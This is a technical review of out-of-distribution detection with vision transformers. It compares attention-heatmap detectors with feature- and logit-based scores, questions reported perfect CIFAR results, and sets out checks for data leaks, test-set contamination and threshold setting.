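An AUROC that rounds to 100.00% means that at most one in 20,000 pairs of in-distribution and out-of-distribution images is ranked in the wrong order. The method would have to distinguish even CIFAR-100's pickup trucks from CIFAR-10's trucks by their heatmaps, so it is worth checking whether the two sets of heatmaps differ for some accidental reason.

### What fine-tuning and pre-training contribute

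Two further experiments give some idea of where the signal comes from. In one, Cultrera and colleagues left out the fine-tuning on WildCapture, and in the other they trained a ViT from scratch on CIFAR-10, without ImageNet-21k.

| ID and OOD data | Training of the ViT | Classifier accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildCapture, held-out species | Pre-training only | 14.4% | 47.8% |
| WildCapture, held-out species | Pre-training and fine-tuning | 94.3% | 92.6% |
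| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | From scratch | 89.4% | 81.9% |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Pre-training and fine-tuning | 97.8% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | From scratch | 89.4% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | Pre-training and fine-tuning | 97.8% | 100.0% |

Without fine-tuning, the WildCapture heatmaps were useless for detection. Their AUROC was 47.8%, slightly below chance, and reversing the score would give only 52.2%. The classification head cannot affect the heatmaps, so the low classification accuracy did not cause this result. Fine-tuning must have changed the attention weights.

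This result suggests that the 92.6% was not merely due to the held-out animals being larger or less centred than the others, since the pre-trained network's heatmaps would probably have reflected that difference too. The result fits better with the idea that attention depends on learned parts. ImageNet-21k covers many animals, so pre-training may have made the held-out species about as familiar as the rest, while fine-tuning adapted the attention to the ID species alone.

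Fine-tuning may also have adapted the attention to particular photographs. Camera traps often take several pictures of the same animal in quick succession, and Cultrera and colleagues do not mention keeping such pictures together when dividing the ID images into training and test sets, so near-duplicates may be in both. Muthivhi and colleagues grouped similar pictures before dividing their data to prevent this. A network that had fitted its attention closely to the training photographs might treat near-duplicates of them differently from all other pictures, including new pictures of the same species. Near-duplicates alone would not explain the result, because they should have similar heatmaps even without fine-tuning, and the AUROC without fine-tuning was at chance.

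On CIFAR, the effect of pre-training depended on how similar the OOD images were to the training data. The network trained from scratch separated SVHN perfectly, so telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 objects does not require knowledge of other classes. Differences in layout or texture might be enough. Against CIFAR-100, its AUROC fell to 81.9%, which suggests that the near-OOD result relies heavily on pre-training. However, the network trained from scratch was also a worse classifier, so the drop could come from learning the ten ID classes less well as well as from not knowing other classes.

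The two experiments used different datasets, which limits the conclusions that can be drawn from them together. Fine-tuning was essential to the WildCapture result, but Cultrera and colleagues did not test the pre-trained network on CIFAR without fine-tuning, so the perfect CIFAR scores may have a different cause.

### Heatmaps compared with images

The WildCapture experiments did not test a distance-based score on the internal vectors of the same fine-tuned ViT. Fine-tuning changes both these vectors and the attention weights, so the vectors might separate the held-out species just as well. On CIFAR, Cultrera and colleagues compare their method with published results from other networks. Fort and colleagues had already come close to 100% on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 using a ViT's internal vectors.

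The study also lacks an autoencoder trained on the photographs themselves, so it is unclear how much of the performance depends on attention.

In *ThirdEye*, Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022) made this comparison for a different task, predicting when a simulated self-driving car is about to leave the road. Their heatmaps show how strongly each pixel of the camera image affects the predicted steering angle. The maps are computed from the gradients of a convolutional network, not from attention weights. One autoencoder reconstructed the heatmaps and another reconstructed the camera images, each with a bottleneck of two numbers.

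Both autoencoders learned from normal driving in sunny weather. Stocco and colleagues then tested them in unfamiliar weather and light, and in sunny weather with faulty versions of the driving network. In the table, precision and recall refer to the car's failures rather than to OOD images.

| Test | Precision, heatmaps | Precision, images | Recall, heatmaps | Recall, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
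| Extreme weather and light | 27% | 23% | 89% | 87% |
| Milder weather | 34% | 23% | 98% | 98% |
| Faulty driving network | 69% | 48% | 100% | 74% |

The heatmaps had their clearest advantage over camera images when the driving network was faulty. This makes sense because the images then look normal until the car leaves the road, so an autoencoder trained on them has little to detect. In unfamiliar weather, a case closer to OOD detection, the two autoencoders had nearly the same recall, and the one trained on heatmaps gave somewhat fewer false alarms.

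Stocco and colleagues report the F3 score, which combines precision and recall but gives recall more weight. Averaged over all the tests, it was 85% for heatmaps and 57% for images. In extreme weather and light, they report 79% for heatmaps and 33% for images. This gap is far larger than the precision and recall figures would suggest, since those are similar for heatmaps and images and support a more modest advantage for heatmaps on unfamiliar images.

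### A later detector with additional inputs

There seems to be no independent replication of the perfect CIFAR scores. The closest follow-up, *Enhancing Abnormality identification* (Maiano, Casadei and Amerini, 2025), adapted the method to detect deepfakes and also tested it on CIFAR-10. It used a very small DeiT classifier and a variational autoencoder, which adds random noise at the bottleneck during training and penalises codes that stray from a standard distribution. The noise and penalty can limit how much information passes through the bottleneck, even though it has 1,024 numbers.

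They also replaced the simple reconstruction score with a network trained to separate ID from OOD examples. Its inputs are the squared error at every pixel of the heatmap, the class token's final vector and the softmax probabilities. In one version, the OOD examples were ID images altered with blur, noise, rotation or heavy compression. Another version added real images from CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

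| OOD dataset | AUROC, altered images only | AUROC, with real OOD images | AUROC, highest softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 69.1% | 93.4% | 87.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 84.0% | 99.7% | 88.9% |
| SVHN | 95.4% | 98.1% | 91.5% |
| Textures | 94.9% | 99.4% | 89.9% |

The softmax figures are published results for a different classifier, whose accuracy was 95.1% compared with DeiT's 97.5%. Even so, the detector trained on altered images did surprisingly badly against CIFAR-100, given that its inputs included the softmax probabilities. The altered images probably taught it to detect covariate shift, whereas CIFAR-100 mainly adds new classes.

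Training with real OOD images raised the AUROC to 93.4% against CIFAR-100 and 99.7% against Tiny-ImageNet. These figures measure how well the detector recognises images from datasets it had trained on, which is easier than detecting images from unfamiliar datasets.

The experiment does not refute the earlier result, because the classifier, the autoencoder and the final score all differed. Maiano and colleagues did not report how well the reconstruction error works by itself. But the 69.1% shows that adding a heatmap autoencoder to an accurate ViT does not guarantee good near-OOD detection, even when the detector also uses the class token's vector.

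Maiano and colleagues found another way for the method to fail in their deepfake experiments, where the classifier had to tell real images from generated ones. When the ID images were faces and the OOD images showed other subjects, the best version trained only on altered images reached an AUROC of 93.8%. They then divided the images by generation technique. During training, the attention maps tended to become uniform even though the images varied widely, and a larger DeiT had the same problem. If all the maps are nearly uniform, an autoencoder can reconstruct familiar and unfamiliar ones equally well, so the error is almost useless for telling them apart.

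## Testing an attention-based detector and setting its threshold

An AUROC of 100.00% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 allows almost no mistakes. The standard test sets have 10,000 images each, which gives 100 million pairs with one image from each set. For the AUROC to round to 100.00%, the detector can put at most 5,000 of these pairs in the wrong order. A single CIFAR-10 image that scores higher than half of the CIFAR-100 images would account for all 5,000.

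Some CIFAR-10 images ought to score as high as OOD images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Hybrid Models* (Schlumbom, 2024) shows examples that Fort and colleagues found in the CIFAR-10 test set: a fox labelled "cat", a kangaroo labelled "deer" and a tractor labelled "truck". All three belong to CIFAR-100 classes. If a detector gave these images typical OOD scores but otherwise separated the two datasets perfectly, its AUROC would be about 99.985%, which does not round to 100.00%. The "truck" class also contains pickup trucks, although the dataset's creator meant to leave them out. At 32 by 32 pixels, some deer are hard to tell from rabbits.

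A detector that classifies images by the objects in them should therefore sometimes give results that differ from the labels. A perfect score suggests that it responds to some other difference between the datasets. That difference is not obvious, because CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from the same collection of 80 million tiny images.

### An earlier perfect score

*Deep Hybrid Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cao and Zhang, 2022) had already reported 100% on this task, using a convolutional network without attention. The model adds a normalising flow to a classifier. The flow estimates how densely the training images fill each region of the classifier's internal vector space, and an image in a sparse region gets a high OOD score. Cao and Zhang also used spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch the distances between images, because they wanted the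 density of the vectors to roughly match the density of the images.

The AUROC and AUPR were 100% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, for the reverse, and against SVHN and three other image sets. The main results were averages over ten random seeds. The scores stayed at 100% with a smaller network, even though every comparison method got much worse. This is odd, because a method that depends on the network's internal vectors should perform at least somewhat differently when those vectors are weaker. An accidental difference between the datasets, however, could still be detectable with the smaller network. But the method also scored 100% on a text dataset, which a fault in the image processing cannot explain.

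There seems to have been only one attempt to reproduce these results, and it failed. Cao and Zhang did not publish their code, so Schlumbom rebuilt the model from the paper and tried many settings for the details it did not specify. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, the final version reached an AUROC of 90.6% against CIFAR-100 and 97.4% against SVHN. The softmax score from the same network reached 86.4% and 94.7%. The 90.6% may be slightly too high, since Schlumbom chose the settings mainly by their AUROC against CIFAR-100.

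Schlumbom and Frank (2025) concluded in *Revisiting Deep Hybrid Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that a 100% detection rate appears impossible on the CIFAR-10 benchmark. A missing detail could still explain the gap of more than nine points, but the mislabelled images are a separate reason to doubt the original figure.

### Possible causes

A detector may get a perfect score because the ID images in the test also appeared in training. An autoencoder usually reconstructs its training heatmaps better than new ones. Cultrera and colleagues extracted heatmaps from both training and test images, but do not say which ID images they scored.

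Another of their results suggests that they did not simply compare the two standard CIFAR test sets. For the ViT trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, they report an AUROC of 81.9% and an AUPR of 93.4% against CIFAR-100. With equal numbers of ID and OOD images, as in those test sets, an AUROC of 81.9% limits the AUPR to 90.5%. An AUPR of 93.4% requires the target group to make up at least 66% of the test images. Scoring the 50,000 ID training images against 10,000 OOD images would meet this condition. Scoring 10,000 unseen ID images against all 60,000 CIFAR-100 images would also meet it, and would be harmless. A misprint is also possible.

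The two datasets may also have been processed differently. For example, the code might enlarge their images in different ways, or compress the saved heatmaps for only one of them. *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) found that published results on LSUN, a set of scene photographs, were greatly overestimated. Researchers often shrink these photographs to the size of CIFAR images, and traces of the shrinking could be one reason for the overestimates.

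The signal could also be real. The ViT trained from scratch presumably used the same code, and a leak or processing difference large enough to produce 100% would probably have improved that network's result too. But even if the signal is real, the fox labelled "cat" needs an explanation.

### Checks for a false signal

Most of these checks require only another run of the scoring code:

1. **Score only unseen ID images.** Neither the ViT nor the autoencoder should have trained on them. To measure the effect of a leak, treat the unseen ID images as if they were OOD and compare them with the training images. An AUROC well above 50% means that the detector partly recognises individual photographs.
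2. **Process both datasets identically.** Split the unseen ID images at random and run one half through the code for OOD images. With 5,000 images in each half, the AUROC should fall within about 1.1 points of 50% in 95% of such splits. A larger difference points to a fault in the code. Mixing ID and OOD images in each batch also guards against steps that use the whole batch, such as dividing every map by the batch's largest weight.
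3. **Shuffle the patches of each map.** Put the 196 weights in a different random order for every image, then enlarge the maps and retrain the autoencoder on the shuffled ID maps. This keeps the total and spread of the weights but makes their positions meaningless. If the AUROC stays at 100%, the detector does not need to know where attention falls. The check cannot affect scores such as entropy, which ignore position anyway.
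4. **Try a detector that sees only brightness and contrast.** Compute the mean and standard deviation of each image's pixels, and score how far both lie from their ID averages. Do the same for the heatmaps. If two numbers nearly separate the datasets, the autoencoder's success is weak evidence that it recognises new objects.
5. **Run a feature distance on the same network.** If the class token's vector separates the same images equally well, the maps may add nothing. If it also reaches 100.00%, the data need checking, because Fort and colleagues' best result for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 was 98.5%.
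6. **Choose the settings without the OOD test images.** Picking the layer, the heads or the length of training by the test AUROC inflates the result. A separate OOD dataset can serve for these choices.
7. **Repeat the test with other random seeds and other held-out classes.** A single run may be lucky, and some classes are much easier to detect than others.

The brightness check needs repeating for each pair of datasets, because a simple statistic can work on one pair and fail on another. *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (2024) found that a measure of image complexity, used alone, could not distinguish CIFAR-10 from CelebA, a set of face photographs.

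The seed can change the result a lot. Without spectral normalisation, Cao and Zhang's model reached 100% with some seeds and fell below 90% with others.

A score that works with some held-out classes can be worse than chance with others. In *Testing the Test*, Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) held out each class of three datasets in turn and applied three standard anomaly detectors to raw pixels and the codes of a variational autoencoder. They did not use ViTs. They also measured how often an image's nearest neighbours belong to a different class.

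| Dataset | Neighbours from another class, pixels | AUROC below 50%, pixels | AUROC below 50%, autoencoder codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 24% | 3% of cases | 23% of cases |
| CIFAR-10 | 76% | 43% of cases | 50% of cases |
| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes) | 78% | 43% of cases | 50% of cases |

If classes had no effect on distance, about 90% of the neighbours in a dataset of ten equally sized classes would come from another class. The 76% for CIFAR-10 is not far below that, so a held-out class often lies in the middle of the familiar images. Reversing the score would not help, because the right direction depends on which class is new, and a user does not know that in advance.

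The vectors of a good ViT separate classes much better than pixels do, but its attention maps may not. Counting how many of each map's nearest neighbours belong to other classes would show how well the maps separate them. Cultrera and colleagues report only one AUROC, 92.6%, for the held-out WildCapture species, and another random split could give a quite different result.

### Test sets that contain familiar objects

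Many OOD test sets contain objects from the training classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each set commonly used with ImageNet-1k classifiers. They ignored unclear images and counted those that showed an ImageNet-1k object.

| OOD test set | Images with an ID object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, easy part | 53.4% |
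| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard part | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of these errors come from overlapping labels. For example, Places has a class "hayfield" and ImageNet-1k has a class "hay". In other cases the label is new but the picture includes an object from an ImageNet-1k class, such as a plate beside a table knife or a zebra in a set of striped textures.

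These images limit the score of even a perfect detector. Suppose such a detector separates true OOD images completely and gives the mislabelled ones ordinary ID scores. On Places, its AUROC would be 40.5% + 59.5%/2, or about 70%, and its FPR95 would be about 57%. A reported AUROC near 100% on the uncleaned set would therefore be a warning sign, as it is for CIFAR.

Contamination can also make a better model look worse. Bitterwolf and colleagues describe, for example, a picture of a desert road with a pole beside it. A ViT correctly identified the pole with a probability of 53%, above its threshold of 38%, so the benchmark counted this as a mistake. A weaker ResNet-50 gave its top class, "horse cart", only 9% and was scored as correct for rejecting the picture.

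Removing images that contain ID objects also changes how scores compare. When Bitterwolf and colleagues did this, a ViT's FPR95 on Species fell by 25.6 points with the softmax score and 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis distance. On Places, it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points, respectively. The contaminated sets had therefore understated the Mahalanobis distance's advantage by about seven points.

The replacement test set, NINCO, has 5,879 images in 64 classes, and every image was checked for ImageNet-1k objects. The NINCO paper recommends reporting results for each class, because an average can hide complete failures. Its best detector, a ViT with the Mahalanobis distance, still accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which look like ImageNet's sea lions, and 84% of the donuts, which it often confused with bagels.

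They also supply 17 sets of simple artificial images, including plain black, white and grey ones, which a broken or covered camera might produce. A detector fails on a set if it accepts more than 10% of the images. With a pre-trained ViT, the Mahalanobis distance rejected all the plain images, but another feature-based score, ViM, accepted every white one. Attention-based detectors need this test as well, because a blank picture may produce a smooth, nearly uniform map that an autoencoder could easily reconstruct.

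### A high AUPR with an AUROC below chance

Cultrera and colleagues' ensemble has an AUROC of 41.3% and an AUPR of 90.9% on WildCapture. Both figures can be correct only if the target group makes up at least 89% of the test set, in which case random scores would give an AUPR of about 89%.

Suppose a test has nine target images and one other image, which ranks fifth. Four of the nine targets rank above it, so the AUROC is 44%. The precision is 100% at each of the first four targets and then 5/6, 6/7, 7/8, 8/9 and 9/10 at the rest. The AUPR, which is the average of these nine values, is 93%. If the other image ranked first, which is the worst possible order, the AUPR would be 79%.

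*FlowCon* (2024) reports a similar case, in which a distance-based score has an AUROC of 42.5% for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. The score's AUPR is 81.2% with one group as the target and 13.5% with the other.

### Choosing a threshold

A user can set the threshold without any OOD images. The user first chooses a false-alarm rate α, the share of ID images that the detector may flag by mistake, then scores n held-out ID images and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold τ is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

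With 1,000 held-out images and a target rate of 5%, the threshold is the 951st lowest score. On average, 5% of new ID images from the same source will exceed it. The actual rate depends on which images the user held out, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. With only 100 held-out images, the standard deviation is about 2.1 points, so a rate of 8% or 9% would not be surprising.

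The held-out images must be new to both the ViT and the autoencoder. Training images tend to have lower scores, so using them would make the threshold too low and cause too many false alarms. The images should also be independent, because a thousand camera-trap pictures from 50 bursts contain much less information than a thousand pictures of separate animals.

Plotting the scores before setting the threshold is useful because a high AUROC doesn't guarantee that ID and OOD scores are far apart. In Schlumbom's experiments, the softmax score had an AUROC of 94.7% against SVHN, but the probabilities for both ID and OOD images were concentrated between 0.9 and 1. With scores this close together, a slight change in lighting or camera settings could move many images across the threshold.

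### How many alarms are correct

The threshold controls the share of ID images that cause alarms, but not the share of alarms that are correct. Suppose 1% of 10,000 images are OOD, and a detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It raises 80 true alarms and 495 false ones, so only 14% of its alarms are correct.

The same detector looks much better on a benchmark with more OOD images:

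| OOD share of 10,000 images | True alarms | False alarms | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 50% | 4,000 | 250 | 94% |

Its AUROC could be the same in all three cases.

Whether 14% is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. A biologist who checks every alarm would look at 575 pictures and find 80 of the 100 unfamiliar animals, or about one per seven pictures checked. Without the detector, the biologist would find about one per hundred. But if every alarm stopped a machine, 495 needless stops would probably be unacceptable.

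For half of its alarms to be correct, the detector would have to catch the same 80 images with a false-alarm rate of about 0.8%. Setting a threshold for that rate also takes more data, because only about eight of 1,000 held-out images would score above it.

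## Comparing attention with scores from features and logits

An attention map shows where the class token took its information from, but not what that information was. The table shows the consequences for images with two patches, each with a value vector of two numbers.

| Picture | Attention weights | Value of patch 1 | Value of patch 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck on a road | 0.7, 0.3 | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | (1.4, 0.3) |
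| Goat on a road | 0.7, 0.3 | (0, 2) | (0, 1) | (0, 1.7) |
| Two trucks, attention mostly on one | 0.9, 0.1 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Two trucks, attention split equally | 0.5, 0.5 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |

The truck and the goat have different outputs even though their attention maps are the same. For the two pictures with two trucks, only the maps differ, so they contain information that the output has lost. That information doesn't help detect unfamiliar images, because both pictures show only trucks.

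An attention map adds information to the output only if unfamiliar images differ from familiar ones in where the attention falls but not in the values it collects. This is probably uncommon within a single layer, because if the class token attends to the sky instead of the object, it also collects the sky's values, and its vector changes too. A map is more likely to add information if it comes from an earlier layer, because later layers may discard differences that don't help to classify the known classes.

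### Scores from the logits

The usual alternatives to attention maps start from the class token's final vector h, whose entries (768 in a ViT-Base) are the network's features. The classification head multiplies h by a matrix and adds a constant for each class to get the logits l_c, which softmax turns into probabilities p_c.

| Score | Formula, with higher values for less familiar images |
|---|---|
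| Softmax | −max p_c |
| Max logit | −max l_c |
| Energy | −log Σ exp(l_c) |
| Mahalanobis distance | smallest (h − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ_c) over all classes c |
| Nearest neighbours | distance from h/‖h‖ to its k-th nearest training vector |
| ViM | α‖r‖ − log Σ exp(l_c) |

The first three scores use only the classifier's output. The softmax score doesn't depend on the overall level of the logits, but the other two do. With two classes, logits of 8 and 2 give the winning class a probability of 99.75%, and so do logits of 2 and −4. The energy is about −8 in the first case and −2 in the second, so the energy score ranks the second image as less familiar.

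Max logit and energy usually behave alike. The sum in the energy score is between 1 and C times its largest term, where C is the number of classes, so the two scores differ by at most log C, which is 6.9 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k.

### Scores from the features

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far h lies from the mean μ_c of the nearest class, relative to the normal variation in each direction. This variation is given by the covariance matrix S of the training vectors around their class means. Suppose the vectors have two components, with a variance of 4 horizontally and 0.25 vertically. A vector 2 units from the class mean horizontally scores 2²/4 = 1, while one 2 units away vertically scores 2²/0.25 = 16, because a vertical departure of that size is much more unusual.

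The nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about the shape of the classes in feature space. It rescales all feature vectors to length 1 and measures the distance from an image's vector to the k-th closest training vector. *How to Train Your ViT for OOD Detection* (Müller and Hein, 2024) uses k = 1,000 for ImageNet-1k. Because each class has about 1,200 training images, an image gets a low score only if its vector is close to those of most images in one class or some images in several classes.

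ViM combines features with logits. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, designed it because logits can miss changes in the features. The score takes four steps:

1. Shift the vectors so that the classification head no longer needs its added constants.
2. Find the directions in which the training vectors are largest. For a ViT-Base, Wang and colleagues keep 512 of the 768.
3. Take r, the part of a new vector that lies outside those directions. A familiar image should have a short r.
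4. Multiply its length by a constant α, chosen so that α‖r‖ is on average as large as the highest logit on training images, and treat the result as the logit of an extra "unfamiliar" class.

The ViM score is the softmax probability of this extra class. It ranks images in the same order as the formula in the table, which adds α‖r‖ to the energy score.

How much information the logits lose from the features depends on the number of classes. A CIFAR-10 classifier turns 768 features into ten logits, so h can change in at least 758 independent directions without affecting any logit. For CIFAR-100, there are at least 668 such directions. With ImageNet-1k, a ViT-Base has more logits than features, so the logits can keep all the information in h. If they do, information is lost only when a score reduces the logits to a single number.

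Wang and colleagues' results fit this account. They tested a convolutional network with 2,048 features on ImageNet-1k against texture images. The length of r alone reached an AUROC of 97.7%, compared with 81.1% for energy. For a ViT-Base, the figures were 92.2% and 93.4%, so the length of r no longer had an advantage over energy. However, the ViT was also pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, which may explain part of the change.

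### OODformer's distance

The detector by Koner and colleagues is the best-known early example of OOD detection with a ViT. Their paper describes it under the heading "Attention-based OOD detection", but the detector computes its score from the class token's vector and the softmax output, not from the attention map.

The method fine-tunes a pre-trained ViT on the ID images and computes the mean μ_c and covariance S_c of the class token's final vectors for each class. The distance to class c is

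D_c(x) = (h − μ_c)ᵀ S_c⁻¹ (h − μ_c),

and the smallest D_c is the OOD score. The complete detector flags an image if this distance is above one threshold or the highest softmax probability is below another.

If each class has its own covariance matrix S_c, the matrices can't be inverted for CIFAR-100. Each class has 500 training images, so S_c has a rank of at most 499, but the vectors have 768 components and an inverse would require a rank of 768. An implementation would have to use an approximate inverse, add a small constant to the diagonal, or share one matrix among all the classes, as the standard Mahalanobis score does.

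Koner and colleagues used AUROC to compare the distance with the softmax score from the same ViT and with a distance computed on a ResNet.

| ID dataset | OOD dataset | ViT, distance | ViT, softmax | ResNet, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 98.6% | 97.7% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 99.2% | 97.6% | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 96.1% | 88.9% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 94.6% | 86.2% | 79.0% |

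The Mahalanobis distance helps much more with 100 classes than with ten. Replacing it with the cosine or Euclidean distance changed the CIFAR-10 results by only about two points at most, and Euclidean distance performed worst.

These results are the benchmark for attention maps on CIFAR. The heatmap autoencoder's reported 100% is higher, but it is hard to accept because some test images are mislabelled.

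### Attention or pre-training?

A comparison by Fort and colleagues suggests that a ViT's success with these scores does not show that attention is good at detecting unfamiliar objects. They fine-tuned several pre-trained networks on CIFAR-100 and tested them with CIFAR-10 as the out-of-distribution set. One was an MLP-Mixer, which cuts an image into patches like a ViT but has no attention. It mixes the patches with a small network whose weights are the same for every image.

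| Network | Attention | Labels in pre-training | Accuracy | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | Yes | Yes | 91.0% | 95.5% | 91.9% |
| ViT-Base, fine-tuning stopped early | Yes | Yes | 88.7% | 93.1% | 88.8% |
| ViT-Base, DINO | Yes | No | 89.0% | 88.8% | 81.3% |
| MLP-Mixer | No | Yes | 90.4% | 95.3% | 90.2% |
| BiT, larger ResNet | No | Yes | 91.6% | 90.1% | 83.7% |
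| BiT, smaller ResNet | No | Yes | 87.0% | 81.7% | 81.2% |

With the Mahalanobis distance, the MLP-Mixer, which has no attention map, came within 0.2 points of the ViT. The ResNets did worse, even the one that was slightly more accurate than the ViT. The architecture therefore matters, but a model can do about as well as the ViT without attention.

Pre-training with labels clearly improved detection with the Mahalanobis score. Fort and colleagues took a ViT pre-trained with labels and stopped its fine-tuning early so that its accuracy would match that of the DINO model, but the ViT still had an AUROC more than four points higher. DINO's attention maps follow objects much better than those of many models trained with labels, so a network chosen for an attention-based detector because of its maps may have weaker features for this task.

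Koner and colleagues' tests with a single familiar class also point to pre-training. They treated one CIFAR-10 class as ID and the other nine as OOD, and repeated this for every class. The average AUROC was 95.7%. All the ID training images in each test have the same label, so the network cannot learn from the labels to tell classes apart. Most of the result probably comes from pre-training on ImageNet, which includes many kinds of animals and vehicles.

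As with Koner and colleagues' mountain picture, many of the OOD objects in these tests were probably new to the final classifier but not to the pre-trained network. AUROC is likely to be lower for objects that are new to both than it was in these tests.

ViTs can lose their advantage over ResNets when they have no additional pre-training data. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 56 ResNet-50 models and four ViT-Base models, all trained only on ImageNet-1k. The ViTs were more accurate classifiers, but they were no better at detecting OOD images on average over 21 scores and eight OOD datasets. Four ViTs are too few to show how accuracy and detection are related among ViTs.

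### Results on ImageNet

ImageNet-1k is a harder ID dataset than CIFAR, with larger images and many similar classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on Total Variation Estimation* (Ma, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared the main scores on a ViT-Base, using ImageNet-1k and CIFAR-100 as ID datasets. The ImageNet figures are averages over textures, iNaturalist, Places365 and SUN. The CIFAR-100 figures are averages over textures, house numbers and several sets of scenes, so they cover mostly far-OOD images.

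| Score | AUROC, ImageNet | FPR95, ImageNet | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | FPR95, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 87.4% | 48.1% | 91.9% | 44.9% |
| Energy | 93.0% | 32.3% | 95.0% | 24.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 91.3% | 37.5% | 96.2% | 20.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | 92.6% | 29.3% | 93.0% | 31.7% |
| ViM | 93.1% | 31.1% | 94.0% | 22.7% |

Softmax is clearly the weakest on ImageNet, and the other four are close together. ViM has the best AUROC there, and nearest neighbours has the best FPR95. On CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis distance is best on both measures.

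Ma and colleagues' own method trains an extra layer to estimate how much each image contributes to a statistical distance between ID and OOD data. On ImageNet, it reached 92.3% without real OOD images in training, slightly below the energy score, and 94.8% with them. In this comparison, training on real OOD images helped more than using a more elaborate score.

Gaps of a point or two on these test sets are weak evidence that one score is better than another. The Mahalanobis distance may have done only modestly well partly because some Places images contain ImageNet-1k objects. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that removing such images improved its results more than those of the softmax score.

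### Pre-training decides which score wins

The OOD score that works best for one ViT can be among the worst for another. Wang and colleagues tested two networks with the same base design, a ViT pre-trained on ImageNet-21k and a DeiT trained only on ImageNet-1k. They used ImageNet-1k as the in-distribution data and textures, iNaturalist and two other sets as OOD data. The table gives each network's average AUROCs.

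| Score | ViT, pre-trained on ImageNet-21k | DeiT, ImageNet-1k only |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 89.4% | 79.5% |
| Energy | 94.9% | 72.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 96.0% | 85.0% |
| ViM | 96.2% | 85.3% |

Energy beat softmax by more than five points on the ViT but did worse by almost seven on DeiT. The two networks differ in their training recipes as well as their data, so ImageNet-21k alone may not explain the reversal.

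Müller and Hein examined the question with 296 ViTs. They used the OOD dataset NINCO, which contains no ImageNet-1k objects, and its "unit tests", which are simple artificial images.

With ImageNet-21k pre-training, the Mahalanobis distance worked best on NINCO. It had a lower FPR95 than max logit for all 54 listed ViT-Base models with this pre-training, and the best model accepted only 28.5% of the NINCO images. With CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, max logit did best, and the feature-based scores commonly had an FPR95 above 90%, even after fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k. Müller and Hein suggest that CLIP arranges its features differently because its training uses angles between vectors.

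A detector built on attention maps could depend on pre-training just as strongly, so comparing it with one other score on one ViT would reveal little. If that ViT was pre-trained with CLIP, the attention-map score could easily beat the Mahalanobis distance and still do worse than the highest logit.

### When a feature score accepts a blank picture

Feature scores also have a serious weakness. They can detect difficult near-OOD images and still accept simple artificial ones. Müller and Hein found that this weakness can depend on the learning rate, which sets how far each fine-tuning step changes the weights. The table compares two versions of the same fine-tuning, applied to one network pre-trained on ImageNet-21k. All figures except accuracy are FPR95s.

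| Stage | Accuracy | NINCO, max logit | NINCO, Mahalanobis | Unit tests, max logit | Unit tests, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | – | – | 41.9% | – | 71.5% |
| Fine-tuned, learning rate 0.01 | 84.5% | 46.5% | 31.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuned, learning rate 0.03 | 83.9% | 46.7% | 34.1% | 0.1% | 48.1% |

The two fine-tuned versions have similar accuracy and NINCO results, but with the higher learning rate, the Mahalanobis distance accepts almost half of the artificial images as in-distribution. A user who checked only accuracy and NINCO would miss this problem. Across the 27 models fine-tuned at the higher rate, the Mahalanobis distance accepted between 27.5% and 83.1% of these images, while max logit never accepted more than 1.5%.

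The lower rate worked reliably only for networks pre-trained with the stronger of two settings for weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Each of these 14 networks accepted at most 1% of the artificial images. Müller and Hein suspect that weight decay gives the features a helpful structure and that fine-tuning at the lower rate preserves it.

The way the distance is calculated may help explain the failures. If the training vectors follow the normal distribution that the score assumes, each of the 768 directions adds 1 to the distance on average, so a typical familiar image scores about 768. A blank picture might lack most of this variation. If its vector lay 20 standard deviations from the nearest class mean in one direction but at the mean in all the others, it would score only 400, and the detector would rate it as more familiar than a typical training image.

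One remedy is to flag unusually low distances as well as high ones. Another is the relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the distance to a single normal distribution fitted to all the training vectors. This removes much of the variation unrelated to class. Müller and Hein found it slightly better than the ordinary distance for models trained only on ImageNet-1k, but the overall pattern of failures was similar.

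An attention map could in theory help here, since a white image's map might be much flatter than usual even if its final vector looks ordinary. But max logit already solves this problem with almost no extra computation, so to be useful, an attention score would need to detect failures that the logits miss.

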